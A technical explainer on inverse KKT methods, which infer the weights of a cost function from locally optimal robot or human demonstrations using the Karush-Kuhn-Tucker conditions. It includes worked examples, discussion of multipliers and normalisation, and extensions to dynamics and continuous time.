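# Inverse KKT: recovering cost functions from locally optimal demonstrations

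## What is being inferred, and what are the KKT conditions?

Inverse KKT estimates the cost function that a person or robot was minimising while moving. A cost function gives every possible trajectory a number, lower for better ones. The method infers this function from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone doing a task. It belongs to inverse optimal control, the field that infers costs from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour minimises them. Inverse KKT makes this inference using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that normally hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. Roboticists use the method to teach manipulation skills, and researchers who study human movement use it to estimate how people trade off effort and smoothness when reaching.

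*Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) tests the method on a robot arm that has to learn to open a door. A teacher guides the gripper to the handle and pulls the door open while the robot records its joint angles and the door's position. Replaying those angles works only if the door stays in the same place. If the frame moves by half a metre, the gripper misses the handle. A cost function can still be used after the door moves. If the demonstrated motion was good because it brought the gripper smoothly to the handle, the robot can minimise the same cost for the door's new position and find a new motion.

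### The forward problem

To infer a cost, one needs a model of the problem that the demonstrator solved. This is the forward problem. Write x for the whole trajectory, meaning the joint angles at every time step stacked into one long vector. The forward problem is then:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(x) over x, subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j and hₖ(x) = 0 for every k.

Each cᵢ is a cost feature, a known quantity that the demonstrator may have wanted to keep small, and wᵢ is its cost weight. Englert and colleagues build their features from squares. One is the squared distance between the gripper and an object at the end of the motion, and another is the sum of squared accelerations, which is large when the motion is jerky. Doubling every weight doubles the cost of every trajectory but doesn't change which one is best, so only the ratios between the weights can be inferred.

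The functions g and h express constraints that the motion must satisfy whatever the weights are. Obstacles and joint limits are inequalities. For example, gⱼ(x) might be the clearance that the arm needs from a table minus the clearance it has, which is negative as long as the arm keeps far enough away. Contacts are equalities, so hₖ(x) is the distance between hand and handle and has to be zero. Englert and colleagues make contact a constraint rather than a cost feature because minimising a cost does not guarantee that it reaches zero, and a gripper that stops two millimetres short of the handle cannot open the door. Another equality keeps the door still while the robot is not manipulating it.

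The basic method takes the features and constraints of the forward problem from a designer and infers only the weights from the demonstrations.

### Local optima and the four conditions

A trajectory is a local optimum if it satisfies the constraints and no slightly different trajectory that also satisfies them has a lower cost. Suppose a pillar stands between the arm and the door. The best route around the left and the best route around the right can both be local optima, even if the left one has a much lower cost, because no small change turns one into the other. Inverse KKT requires only that the demonstration be a local optimum, so a teacher who takes the best right-hand route out of habit still meets the requirement.

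Without constraints, the gradient of the cost (the vector of its slopes in all directions) is zero at a local optimum. With constraints it often is not, because the cost would still fall if the arm could go a little further and an obstacle prevents it. The standard way to deal with this is the Lagrangian, which adds every constraint function to the cost with a number of its own in front:

L(x, λ, ν) = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ gⱼ(x) + Σₖ νₖ hₖ(x).

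These numbers are the multipliers, λⱼ for the inequalities and νₖ for the equalities, and each measures how strongly its constraint pushes on the solution. The KKT conditions are requirements on the trajectory and the multipliers together. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, a lecture for an MIT course, gives them in essentially this form:

- Stationarity: Σᵢ wᵢ ∇cᵢ(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ ∇gⱼ(x) + Σₖ νₖ ∇hₖ(x) = 0. The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the trajectory vanishes.
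- Feasibility: gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 and hₖ(x) = 0. The trajectory obeys the constraints.
- Non-negative multipliers: λⱼ ≥ 0. The νₖ may have either sign.
- Complementary slackness: λⱼ gⱼ(x) = 0 for every j. Either an inequality constraint is active, which means that it holds with equality, or its multiplier is zero.

All four conditions can be pictured mechanically, with the cost as a landscape over the space of trajectories and the chosen trajectory as a ball in it. The slope pulls the ball downhill, inequality constraints are walls, and equality constraints are rails. Stationarity means that the forces from the slope, walls and rails cancel, so the ball rests. Feasibility means that the ball is on the rails and on the permitted side of each wall. A wall can push the ball but not pull it, so λⱼ ≥ 0, whereas a rail can push it in either direction. Complementary slackness means that a wall exerts no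 force if the ball doesn't touch it.

For example, a hand slides along a ruler with its rest position at 0 and a target at 3. The two cost features are the squared distances to these points, x² and (x − 3)². With a weight of one half on each, the cost is lowest at x = 1.5. A wall at 1 adds the constraint g(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0, so the lowest cost the hand can reach is at the wall. The slope of the cost there is 1 − 2 = −1, which means the cost would still fall if the hand moved closer to the target. The slope of g is 1, so λ = 1 satisfies the KKT condition −1 + λ · 1 = 0.

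### Where the conditions fail

A local optimum can violate the KKT conditions. The shortest example, from Farina, is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is allowed, so it is optimal. But the slope of the cost there is 1 and the slope of the constraint is 0, so no multiple of the constraint's slope can cancel the cost's. Another of Farina's examples, which looks less contrived, is to maximise x in the region where x and y are at least zero and y is at most (1 − x)³. This region narrows to a sharp tip at (1, 0), which is the optimum. The two boundaries that meet there are both horizontal at the tip, so their gradients are vertical and no combination of them can cancel the horizontal gradient of the cost.

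Mathematicians exclude such cases with a regularity condition, also called a constraint qualification. A common one requires the gradients of the equality constraints and active inequality constraints to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, describe it as the strongest such condition and the most often assumed. It fails for a robot arm if the active constraints fix more degrees of freedom than the arm has.

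This matters for the inverse problem. If the cost in the first example is given an unknown weight w, stationarity becomes w + 0·λ = 0, whose only solution is w = 0. We would then infer from a perfectly optimal demonstration that the demonstrator was minimising nothing.

A trajectory can also satisfy the KKT conditions without being a local minimum. If the cost and the inequality constraints are convex (bowl-shaped) and the equality constraints are linear, every point that meets the conditions is a global minimum. But the forward problem for a robot arm is usually non-convex. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that in non-convex problems, saddle points and even maxima can meet the conditions. They found no such case in their simulations, and they expect recorded human motion to lie closer to minima.

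### Turning the problem round

A motion planner is given the weights w and solves for x and the multipliers λ and ν. This is hard because the features and constraints are nonlinear in x; the position of a gripper, for instance, involves sines and cosines of all the joint angles. In inverse KKT, the demonstration supplies x, so every gradient in the stationarity condition can be evaluated as a vector of numbers. The unknowns w, λ and ν enter only as coefficients of these vectors, which makes the condition linear in them.

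*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) uses the KKT conditions to infer the weights from a demonstration. Feasibility contains none of the unknowns, so it gives no information about the weights and can be dropped. Complementary slackness sets the multipliers to zero for all inequality constraints that are inactive along the demonstration. The remaining conditions are stationarity and the sign condition λ ≥ 0.

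In the ruler example, an observer who sees the hand stop at 1 has to infer the weights. Without a wall, the stationarity condition is 2w₁ − 4w₂ = 0. Normalising the weights to sum to one then gives w₁ = 2/3 for staying near rest and w₂ = 1/3 for reaching the target. With a wall at 1, the condition becomes 2w₁ − 4w₂ + λ = 0 with λ ≥ 0. Any w₂ from 1/3 to 1 satisfies it, since a stronger pull towards the target would only press the hand harder against the wall. An observer who overlooked the wall would infer w₂ = 1/3, although the value that produced the motion was 1/2. Without the normalisation, setting all weights and multipliers to zero would solve the equations for any trajectory.

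Recorded motions rarely satisfy the KKT equations exactly, so inverse KKT chooses the weights that minimize the stationarity residual r. This residual is the part of the cost gradient that the constraint forces do not cancel.

The obvious alternative to inverse KKT is a bilevel method, which tries a set of weights, solves the forward problem with them, compares the result with the demonstration and then tries new weights. The outer search often works without derivatives, as Dahmani and colleagues note, so it needs many forward solutions, each a complete trajectory optimisation. Englert and Toussaint gave the same reason for avoiding such searches when there are many weights to find in their 2014 paper *Inverse KKT Motion Optimization*, the first under that name. Bečanović and colleagues describe inverse KKT as a bilevel method with the inner loop removed and the size of the inner problem's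 KKT residual used as the loss. If the cost is linear in the weights, the computer evaluates the gradients once for each demonstration and plans no motion during estimation.

But without the inner loop, inverse KKT never compares the demonstrated motion with the motion that the candidate weights produce. Instead, Englert and Toussaint state as their main assumption that other trajectories which satisfy the KKT conditions for the learned cost will resemble the demonstrations. Researchers can test this afterwards by solving the forward problem once with the recovered weights, but according to Bečanović and colleagues, those who use the method on human motion rarely do.

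### Where the idea comes from

The KKT conditions date from Karush's unpublished 1939 master's thesis and a 1951 paper by Kuhn and Tucker. The inverse question came from control engineering. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, the rule that turns the measured state of a machine into a command, and asked for all the costs that this law minimises. Kalman solved this for linear machines with one control variable, a linear control law and a quadratic cost, none of them changing over time. A stable control law of this kind is optimal exactly when a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. In plainer terms, the feedback has to reduce the effect of variations in the machine's components.

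That gloss comes from Obermayer and Muckler (1965), who took up the question within about a year in a NASA report, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. They complained that engineers chose cost functions by trial and error, changing them until the resulting controller looked good, so the cost hardly expressed what anyone wanted. They also wanted to know what human operators optimise when they steer a machine, and tried the calculation on published models of such operators, but the results were inconclusive. Their more lasting point was a warning that if the cost can be chosen freely, every control system is optimal for some cost, even an unstable system. Kalman's restriction to quadratic costs kept the question from becoming empty, and in inverse KKT the fixed list of cost features has to serve the same purpose.

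Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd introduced the KKT conditions to this problem in 2011, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*. They studied decisions that someone makes repeatedly under changing circumstances, such as purchases at changing prices. They counted a decision as approximately optimal if it nearly satisfied the conditions, and showed that finding the weights is then a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. In one simulation, they estimated a consumer's utility function from 200 observations of demand for five products. Although the true function was not quadratic, the quadratic function they fitted had a relative error of 6% on fresh data.

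Keshavarz and colleagues assumed a convex forward problem. Englert and Toussaint extended the approach to the non-convex problems of robot motion and called it inverse KKT. Their first version handled only inequality constraints. Their later work with Vien added equality constraints, which can describe a hand that keeps hold of a door handle. *Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives* (2026) still uses the term, applying it to any method that estimates the weights by assuming the observed motion satisfies the KKT conditions.

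## How does a demonstration become a convex problem for the weights?

Suppose that a person's hand comes to rest at the point (1, 1) in a plane. The person wants the hand close to a resting place a = (0, 0) and also close to a target b = (4, −2), but a shelf keeps the hand at a height of at least 1. If x = (x₁, x₂) is the position of the hand, the forward problem is:

minimise w₁‖x − a‖² + w₂‖x − b‖² over x, subject to x₂ ≥ 1.

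Here ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector. An observer knows a, b, the shelf and the point where the hand stopped, and wants to find the two weights.

At (1, 1) the first cost feature has the gradient 2(x − a) = (2, 2) and the second has the gradient 2(x − b) = (−6, 6). In the form that the KKT conditions use, the shelf is the constraint g(x) = 1 − x₂ ≤ 0. It is active, and its gradient is (0, −1). The stationarity residual is therefore:

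r = w₁(2, 2) + w₂(−6, 6) + λ(0, −1) = (2w₁ − 6w₂, 2w₁ + 6w₂ − λ).

Both components are linear in the unknowns w₁, w₂ and λ. The squared length of the residual, (2w₁ − 6w₂)² + (2w₁ + 6w₂ − λ)², is therefore a sum of squares of linear expressions. Such a sum is always convex, because along any straight line in the space of unknowns it is constant or a parabola that opens upwards. A convex function has no local minimum worse than the global one, so the result does not depend on where the solver starts.

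In this example the residual can reach zero. The first component is zero when w₁ = 3w₂, and since the weights must sum to one, w = (0.75, 0.25). The second component is then zero when λ = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Solving the forward problem with these weights confirms the answer. Without the shelf, the lowest cost is at the weighted average of a and b, which is (1, −0.5). The shelf raises the hand from there to (1, 1).

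An observer who overlooks the shelf leaves out λ and minimises (2w₁ − 6w₂)² + (2w₁ + 6w₂)², which simplifies to 8w₁² + 72w₂². With weights that sum to one, the minimum is at w = (0.9, 0.1). The observer wrongly attributes the push of the shelf to a lack of interest in the target. If we put the shelf back and solve the forward problem with these weights, the hand stops at x₁ = 0.4 instead of x₁ = 1.

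*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2018) reports the same error in a simulation of a less artificial problem. A motor swings a pendulum with a torque of at most 5 newton-metres, and the task is to recover the cost function from two-second pieces of the motion. In pieces that begin before 0.96 seconds, the motor runs at its torque limit for part of the time. Leaving out the limit gave wrong weights for these pieces and nearly correct weights for later ones. Including it gave weights close to the true values for all pieces.

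### The general form

For a robot, the demonstration x̂ is a long vector. Seven joints recorded at 200 instants make 1,400 numbers, and the residual has just as many components. Put the gradients of the cost features at x̂ side by side as the columns of a matrix G. Do the same with the inequality constraints in a matrix A and the equality constraints in a matrix B. The residual is then:

r = Gw + Aλ + Bν.

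Once x̂ is fixed, G, A and B are constant matrices, so the inverse problem can be convex even if the forward problem is not.

The restrictions on the unknowns also preserve convexity, because w ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and complementary slackness are all linear. Complementary slackness, λⱼgⱼ(x̂) = 0, is linear in λⱼ because gⱼ(x̂) is a known number at the demonstration x̂, whereas in the forward problem both λⱼ and gⱼ(x) are unknown.

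Several demonstrations of one task share the same weights, but each has its own multipliers, because an arm that starts from a different position may press against different obstacles or press harder. In the standard method, as Rickenbach and colleagues describe it, the observer sums the squared residuals of all demonstrations and minimises the total over one set of weights and a separate set of multipliers for each demonstration. A sum of convex functions is convex, so adding demonstrations makes the problem larger but keeps it convex.

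Most of the work in setting up the problem goes into the gradients, which become laborious to work out if the cost contains jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) or the rate of change of joint torques. *Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives* derives formulas for these gradients. On a simulated chain of 128 joints, computing the gradients with these formulas took about 0.1 seconds, whereas numerical differentiation, which changes each variable slightly and records the effect, took about 10 seconds.

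The same work tests whether the method recovers known weights. It first computes optimal two-second motions for a simulated three-joint arm, using three to five equally weighted features, and then solves Gw = 0 with non-negative weights that sum to one. The absolute errors in the weights added up to between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. In a harder test on a seven-joint arm, where the torque feature had only a hundredth of the weight of the others, the total error was still about 10⁻⁷. Because the demonstrations were exact optima of the assumed cost, these results confirm the algebra and the gradients but provide no evidence about people.

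Bečanović and colleagues show theoretically that if the data are exact and some choice of weights explains them perfectly, inverse KKT solves the inverse problem in polynomial time, so its computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no polynomial-time method is known for solving them in general.

### The residual program

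Keshavarz and colleagues stated the convex problem in a more general form than a sum of squares. For each demonstration d they define two residuals that depend on the unknowns. One is the stationarity residual r. The other, r_comp, lists the products λⱼgⱼ(x̂) and measures how badly complementary slackness fails. Two further residuals, for violated constraints, contain no unknowns and drop out. The program is:

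minimise Σ_d φ(r⁽ᵈ⁾, r_comp⁽ᵈ⁾) over w and all λ⁽ᵈ⁾ and ν⁽ᵈ⁾, subject to λ⁽ᵈ⁾ ≥ 0 and w ∈ W.

The set W contains the weights the observer considers possible, and it must be convex. The penalty φ can be any convex function that is zero when both residuals are zero and positive otherwise. Keshavarz and colleagues use the sum of squares in all their examples. They also mention the Huber penalty, which grows only linearly for large residuals, so a few badly fitting observations have less influence.

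If the minimum is zero and the demonstrations obey the constraints, the estimated cost explains every demonstration exactly. If many residuals are still large at the minimum, no cost in the permitted family describes the behaviour well. In the convex forward problems that Keshavarz and colleagues study, an exact explanation means that each decision is a global optimum, but for a robot arm it means only that each motion satisfies the KKT conditions.

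The standard method, which Menner and colleagues also use, requires complementary slackness to hold exactly, whereas Keshavarz and colleagues only penalise violations. If the observer records the hand at (1, 1.01), slightly above the shelf, exact complementary slackness requires λ = 0, and the estimate jumps to about (0.90, 0.10), as if there were no shelf. With a squared penalty, a multiplier of 3 adds a penalty of only (0.01 × 3)² = 0.0009, and the estimate stays at (0.75, 0.25) to three decimals. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) penalises violations of the same two conditions for demonstrations that are only approximately optimal.

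Keshavarz and colleagues apply the conditions outside robotics, to a consumer who buys non-negative amounts x of five products at prices p and minimises the money spent minus the utility, pᵀx − U(x). For a product the consumer buys, stationarity requires the last unit to be worth exactly its price. For a product the consumer does not buy, the multiplier is the amount by which the price exceeds the value of a first unit. The researchers drew prices at random between 8 and 12 and computed 200 purchases from a utility function built from square roots. They then fitted a quadratic utility with 20 unknown coefficients, requiring it to be concave, so that further units never gain in value, and to increase up to the largest demand observed.

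The relative error was 5.4% on the 200 purchases and 6% on new ones, which suggests that the fit carries over to new prices. Because the simulated consumer made no mistakes, the error must come from fitting a quadratic to a non-quadratic function. A seller could use the fitted utility to choose prices that produce a desired level of demand.

In their other main example, Keshavarz and colleagues imitate a computationally demanding controller with one that needs less computation. The system has ten state variables and four inputs, is subject to random disturbances, and limits each input to 0.1 in magnitude. The original controller uses receding horizon control: at every step it plans a sequence of future moves, carries out the first and plans again. The simpler controller plans only one step ahead, minimising the immediate cost plus a quadratic estimate zᵀPz of all later costs, where z is the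 expected next state. The matrix P corresponds to the weights. They estimated P from the first 100 steps of a simulation, then ran both controllers for 1,000 steps under identical disturbances. The average cost per step was 173.4 for the imitation and 173.0 for the original.

That is a difference of about 0.2%, even though the original controller does not minimise a cost of the form the researchers fitted. An engineer who wants a fast controller doesn't need P to be what the original was minimising. But the result comes from one randomly generated machine.

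*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (Li, Wu and Mao, 2025) also tested the residual program, among other methods, on exact data. Its forward problem chooses ten non-negative quantities with a total of at most three. The cost per unit of each quantity has an unknown part and a known part that varies between observations. With 50 observations, the estimates already led to the correct decisions, although the errors in the ten unknown parts still added up to 0.96. That total fell to 0.04 only with 1,000 observations.

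### Eliminating the multipliers

Englert and colleagues remove the multipliers before solving the problem, so only the weights remain unknown. Each cost feature is a square, cᵢ = fᵢ², where fᵢ might be one coordinate of the offset between gripper and handle. Column i of G is therefore 2fᵢ(x̂)∇fᵢ(x̂).

They first discard the inactive inequality constraints, whose multipliers are zero. The gradients of the remaining constraints become the columns of a matrix N, and their multipliers form a vector m. The residual is now r = Gw + Nm. For any fixed w, finding the m that makes r shortest is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative of ‖r‖² with respect to m to zero gives Nᵀ(Gw + Nm) = 0, and hence:

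m = −(NᵀN)⁻¹NᵀGw.

The inverse exists if the constraint gradients are linearly independent, which is the regularity condition that the KKT conditions commonly need anyway. Inserting m into the residual leaves:

r = PGw, with P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

The matrix P is a projection. Applied to a vector, it removes everything that a combination of constraint gradients could produce and leaves the rest unchanged. What remains points in directions in which the trajectory could change slightly without breaking an active constraint. Applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once, and P is symmetric, so the squared residual is ‖PGw‖² = wᵀGᵀPGw. Adding up GᵀPG over all demonstrations gives a matrix Λ, and the whole method becomes:

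minimise wᵀΛw over w, subject to w ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the restrictions are linear. Λ has no negative eigenvalues, because wᵀΛw is a sum of squared lengths, so the program is convex and can be solved quickly with standard solvers. Λ has one row and one column per weight, so ten weights give a ten-by-ten matrix regardless of the number or length of the demonstrations.

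In the shelf example, the constraint gradient is vertical, so P keeps the horizontal part of a vector and removes the vertical part. The feature gradients (2, 2) and (−6, 6) become (2, 0) and (−6, 0). The matrix Λ has rows (4, −12) and (−12, 36), and wᵀΛw equals (2w₁ − 6w₂)², which is again smallest when w₁ = 3w₂. The vertical pull on the hand no longer affects the result, because the shelf would cancel it at any strength.

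The projection therefore discards some information. When a gripper holds a door handle, the projection removes the directions that would separate the two. The demonstration can show how the teacher prefers to move while holding on, but not whether the cost function would favour letting go. When the robot plans its own motion, the constraint has to keep the gripper on the handle.

### The sign of the multipliers

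The formula for m can produce a negative number for any constraint. This is valid for equality constraints, since a rail can push either way, but it violates one of the KKT conditions for inequality constraints. The elimination is therefore exact for contacts but can go wrong for obstacles, joint limits and the inequality that Englert and colleagues use to make the robot push a box only in the direction of contact.

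The quadratic program can return a residual of zero even when its weights do not predict the demonstrated motion. Suppose we replace the shelf with a ceiling at the same height, so that the constraint becomes x₂ ≤ 1. Its gradient changes from (0, −1) to (0, 1), but the projection stays the same, so the program again returns w = (0.75, 0.25) and a residual of zero. However, the multiplier is now −3, which means the ceiling would have to pull the hand up. With these weights, a person under a ceiling would let the hand drop to (1, −0.5).

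Menner and colleagues avoid this by keeping the multipliers as unknowns and requiring λ ≥ 0. Their problem stays convex as long as the cost is linear in its parameters. Under the ceiling, the best permitted multiplier is zero, the estimate becomes (0.9, 0.1), and the squared residual is 7.2. The weights are no more useful than before, but the large residual shows that the assumed forward problem doesn't fit the demonstration.

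Keeping the multipliers makes the problem larger, since every active constraint adds an unknown at each time step of each demonstration. One can instead eliminate the multipliers, solve the smaller problem, and compute them afterwards. If all the inequality multipliers are non-negative, the solution is also optimal for the larger problem with the sign condition, because the smaller problem allows a wider set of solutions and its best one meets that condition. If some are negative, one has to solve the larger problem.

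### Normalisation

Without a normalisation, w = 0 with all multipliers zero would solve any of these programs. Keshavarz and colleagues point out that if some combination of features is constant, a cost made of this combination also explains every demonstration, so the set W has to exclude it.

Englert and colleagues require the weights to sum to one. If the weights are non-negative, this keeps a rescaled version of every non-zero candidate, because all rescalings of a candidate lie on one ray from the origin, and the weights sum to one at exactly one point on that ray. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact. In a 2015 version of the method, Englert and Toussaint required a sum of at least one. This changes little, because scaling the weights down reduces any positive residual, so minimizing the residual brings the sum down to one.

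If weights may be negative, the normalisation can exclude the true weights. In one test problem, Li and colleagues had to set the last of ten parameters to 1 instead of 0.5, because the true parameters would otherwise have summed to zero and no rescaling could have satisfied the normalisation.

The other common rule sets one weight to one. It suits problems in which part of the cost is known, such as the price the consumer pays or the immediate cost of controlling the machine. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) gives it as one example of a linear condition that excludes the zero solution. The rule fails if the chosen feature's true weight is zero, because rescaling cannot turn zero into one. Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl also fixed part of the cost in a 2012 least-squares method, but Englert and colleagues object that this method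 does not prevent the remaining weights from becoming zero or negative.

Keshavarz and colleagues chose the sum rule for an example in which no part of the cost was known in advance. In this example, three producers supply five consumers through a network. They estimated the producers' costs, as polynomials, and the transport costs from 240 observed patterns of demand and supply. The predicted production levels were off by an average of 7.8% for these patterns and 9.6% for new ones.

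The choice of rule doesn't affect the ratio of the weights if the residual can reach zero and the rule permits the true ratio. With the shelf taken into account, fixing w₁ = 1 gives w₂ = 1/3 and fixing w₂ = 1 gives w₁ = 3, so the ratio is three to one either way. But an observer who overlooks the shelf has to minimise 8w₁² + 72w₂², which cannot reach zero, and the ratio then depends on the rule. Requiring the weights to sum to one gives (0.9, 0.1), so the person seems to care mostly about rest. Fixing w₁ = 1 gives (1, 0), so the person seems to care only about rest, and fixing w₂ = 1 gives (0, 1), so the person seems to care only about the target.

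When the residual is not zero, even the units of a feature affect the result. Doubling the numbers that express the second feature, while keeping the sum rule, changes the estimated ratio from 9 : 1 to 18 : 1 after conversion back to the old units. Solving again with another normalisation is therefore a useful check. If the ratios change noticeably, the residual is too far from zero for the weights to mean much.

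If a squared feature fᵢ² is exactly zero at the demonstration, its gradient 2fᵢ∇fᵢ is also zero, so putting all the weight on that feature gives a zero residual whichever normalisation is used. Englert and colleagues avoid this by turning any candidate feature that has the same value in all demonstrations into an equality constraint and removing it from the cost.

### When convexity is lost

The derivation requires the residual to be linear in the estimated parameters, but these don't have to be independent weights. Englert and colleagues often compute the weights from a smaller set of parameters ρ through a fixed matrix, w = Mρ, so that several features can share a parameter. The residual is still linear in ρ, so the problem remains a convex quadratic program.

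The researchers also tried to avoid hand-designed features by building the cost from bell-shaped functions centred on the demonstrated positions. The cost is linear in the unknown heights of these functions, so the program again minimises a quadratic function, with the heights constrained to sum to one. The program was easy to solve, but the learned cost generalised badly. The researchers trained it on four motions of a point that has to touch a line on its way to a goal, and tested it on eight others. The total deviation from the correct motions was 66, compared with 0.47 for the version with hand-designed features.

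Some problems that look nonlinear become linear after a change of unknowns. If the observer of the hand does not know the target b, the gradient of the second feature's cost, 2w₂(x̂ − b), contains the product of two unknowns, w₂ and b. If we write v for w₂b, the gradient becomes 2w₂x̂ − 2v, which is linear in w₂ and v. Dividing v by w₂ at the end recovers the target. One stopping point would not be enough to find this many unknowns, but the problem is convex.

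No such substitution exists if the weights depend on the parameters in a more complicated way. Englert and colleagues consider a weight that rises and falls over time as a bell curve. They estimate its centre and width to determine when a feature matters. These two parameters appear inside an exponential, and the squared residual can have several minima. The researchers use a general nonlinear solver and restart it from different initial values, which doesn't guarantee that the best result is the global minimum.

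Trying to select only a few relevant features can also make the problem non-convex. Englert and colleagues suggest replacing the condition Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 with Σᵢ wᵢᵖ = 1 for some p greater than 2, which favours solutions with many zero weights but restricts the search to a curved surface. They also suggest subtracting wᵀw from the loss, which favours concentrated weights and keeps the constraints linear. This can still make the problem non-convex, because the subtracted term curves the loss downwards in every direction, and where the demonstrations fit well, Λ has little upward curvature to offset it.

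## How does the method handle motion over time?

Englert and colleagues treat a trajectory as a sequence of robot configurations and compute velocities and accelerations from the differences between neighbouring ones. This is enough for an arm that can follow any smooth planned path, but not for a car, which cannot slide sideways, or a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it up. For such systems, the forward problem has to include the dynamics, which describe how the system moves.

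Let xₜ now stand for the state of the system at time step t and uₜ for its input, such as the motor torques. The state of an arm consists of its joint angles and joint velocities. The dynamics then enter as an equality constraint at each step, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Each of these constraints has its own multipliers, one for every component of the state, which control engineers call costates. Write νₜ for the costates of the constraint that produces xₜ. Write Fₜ and Eₜ for the matrices of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and the current input. Stationarity then gives two conditions at each step:

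νₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ₓcᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼₜ ∇ₓgⱼ + Fₜᵀνₜ₊₁

0 = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ᵤcᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼₜ ∇ᵤgⱼ + Eₜᵀνₜ₊₁

Here ∇ₓ and ∇ᵤ are gradients with respect to the state and input at step t. The condition for νₜ runs backwards in time. If no inequality constraint is active, νₜ is the rise in total cost per unit of change in xₜ, with the later inputs held fixed. Part of that rise occurs at step t and the rest later, because a change in one state carries over into the next. The condition for the input means that a slightly larger input would raise the cost at step t by exactly as much as it lowers the cost of later steps.

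Suppose a point moves along a line by xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and the cost is w₁ times the sum of the squared inputs plus w₂ times the sum of the squared positions. If the point starts at 13 and takes three steps, with equal weights, the optimal positions are 13, 5, 2 and 1, so the inputs are −8, −3 and −1. To recover the weights, an observer works backwards from the last step to compute the costates ν₃ = 2w₂, ν₂ = 4w₂ + ν₃ = 6w₂ and ν₁ = 10w₂ + ν₂ = 16w₂. The three input conditions are −16w₁ + ν₁ = 0, −6w₁ + ν₂ = 0 and −2w₁ + ν₃ = 0, and each gives w₁ = w₂.

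### The stacked system

Stacking the two conditions over all time steps of a recorded trajectory gives the residuals:

rₓ = Gₓw + Aₓλ + Bₓν

rᵤ = Gᵤw + Aᵤλ + Bᵤν

The residual is still r = Gw + Aλ + Bν, with its rows sorted into state rows and input rows, so the convex problem for the weights keeps its form but becomes larger. A seven-joint arm has 14 state components and 7 inputs, so 200 steps give 4,200 equations and 2,800 costates. But most entries of B are zero, because each row involves the costates of at most two neighbouring steps.

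*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that Bₓ always has an inverse, so one can set rₓ to zero, solve for the costates and insert them into rᵤ, as in the example of the moving point. This leaves 1,400 equations for the arm. It gives the same weights as minimising both residuals together when the data are exact, but the results can differ when they are not, because eliminating the costates assigns the whole mismatch to the inputs.

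### Human walking

In an early application of this system, *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control* (Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl, 2012) models a human walker as a unicycle, which moves only in the direction it faces. The state is the position and heading, and the inputs are the forward speed and turning rate. The cost is the squared turning rate plus w times the squared speed, summed over time. Because the weight on turning is fixed at one, the only unknowns are w and the costates, which can be found by ordinary least squares.

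They first simulated a path with w = 3.7 and added noise to the positions and headings, with standard deviations between 0.00001 and 0.01. The estimate reached the correct value at every noise level, although noisier data required a longer stretch of the path. The calculation took 0.032 seconds. However, they averaged 60 noisy copies of the path before estimating, which reduces the noise by a factor of nearly eight and makes the test easier than using a single recording.

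The real walks came from an earlier experiment in which people crossed a gymnasium from a fixed starting point to a porch whose position and orientation varied. To turn the estimated weight back into a path, Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues ran the costate equations forwards from the estimated initial costates. The resulting path missed the porch because their residual did not include the end-point constraint, so they adjusted the initial costates by gradient descent until the path reached the porch. The whole procedure took 0.076 seconds for one walk and 16 seconds for 15 walks together. The weight estimated from 15 walks gave paths closer to the recorded ones than the weight from a single walk.

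The fit was still imperfect, and Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues attribute this to the unicycle model. They judged the fit from plotted paths and did not compare their method with others, so the study is better evidence for the speed of the calculation than for what walkers minimise. *Generation of human walking paths* later achieved a closer match with simpler cost functions, partly by formulating the problem in space instead of time.

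### Continuous time

If the time steps shrink towards zero, the dynamics become ẋ = f(x, u), where the dot denotes a rate of change. The stationarity conditions turn into those of Pontryagin's minimum principle, the standard necessary conditions for optimal control in continuous time. Without inequality constraints, the residuals at each moment are:

rₓ = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ₓcᵢ + Fᵀν + ν̇

rᵤ = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ᵤcᵢ + Eᵀν

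F and E now contain the derivatives of ẋ. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013), minimise the squared length of this residual, integrated over the whole motion. Because ν is now an unknown function of time instead of a list of numbers, they treat w and ν as the state of an auxiliary system and ν̇ as its input. The residual is linear in this state and input, so finding the best ν̇ is a linear-quadratic control problem, which can be solved with a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. Solving this equation backwards from the end of the motion gives the minimum of the integral as a quadratic function of w and the initial value of ν. Both can then be found by solving a single least-squares problem, with a normalisation such as fixing one weight.

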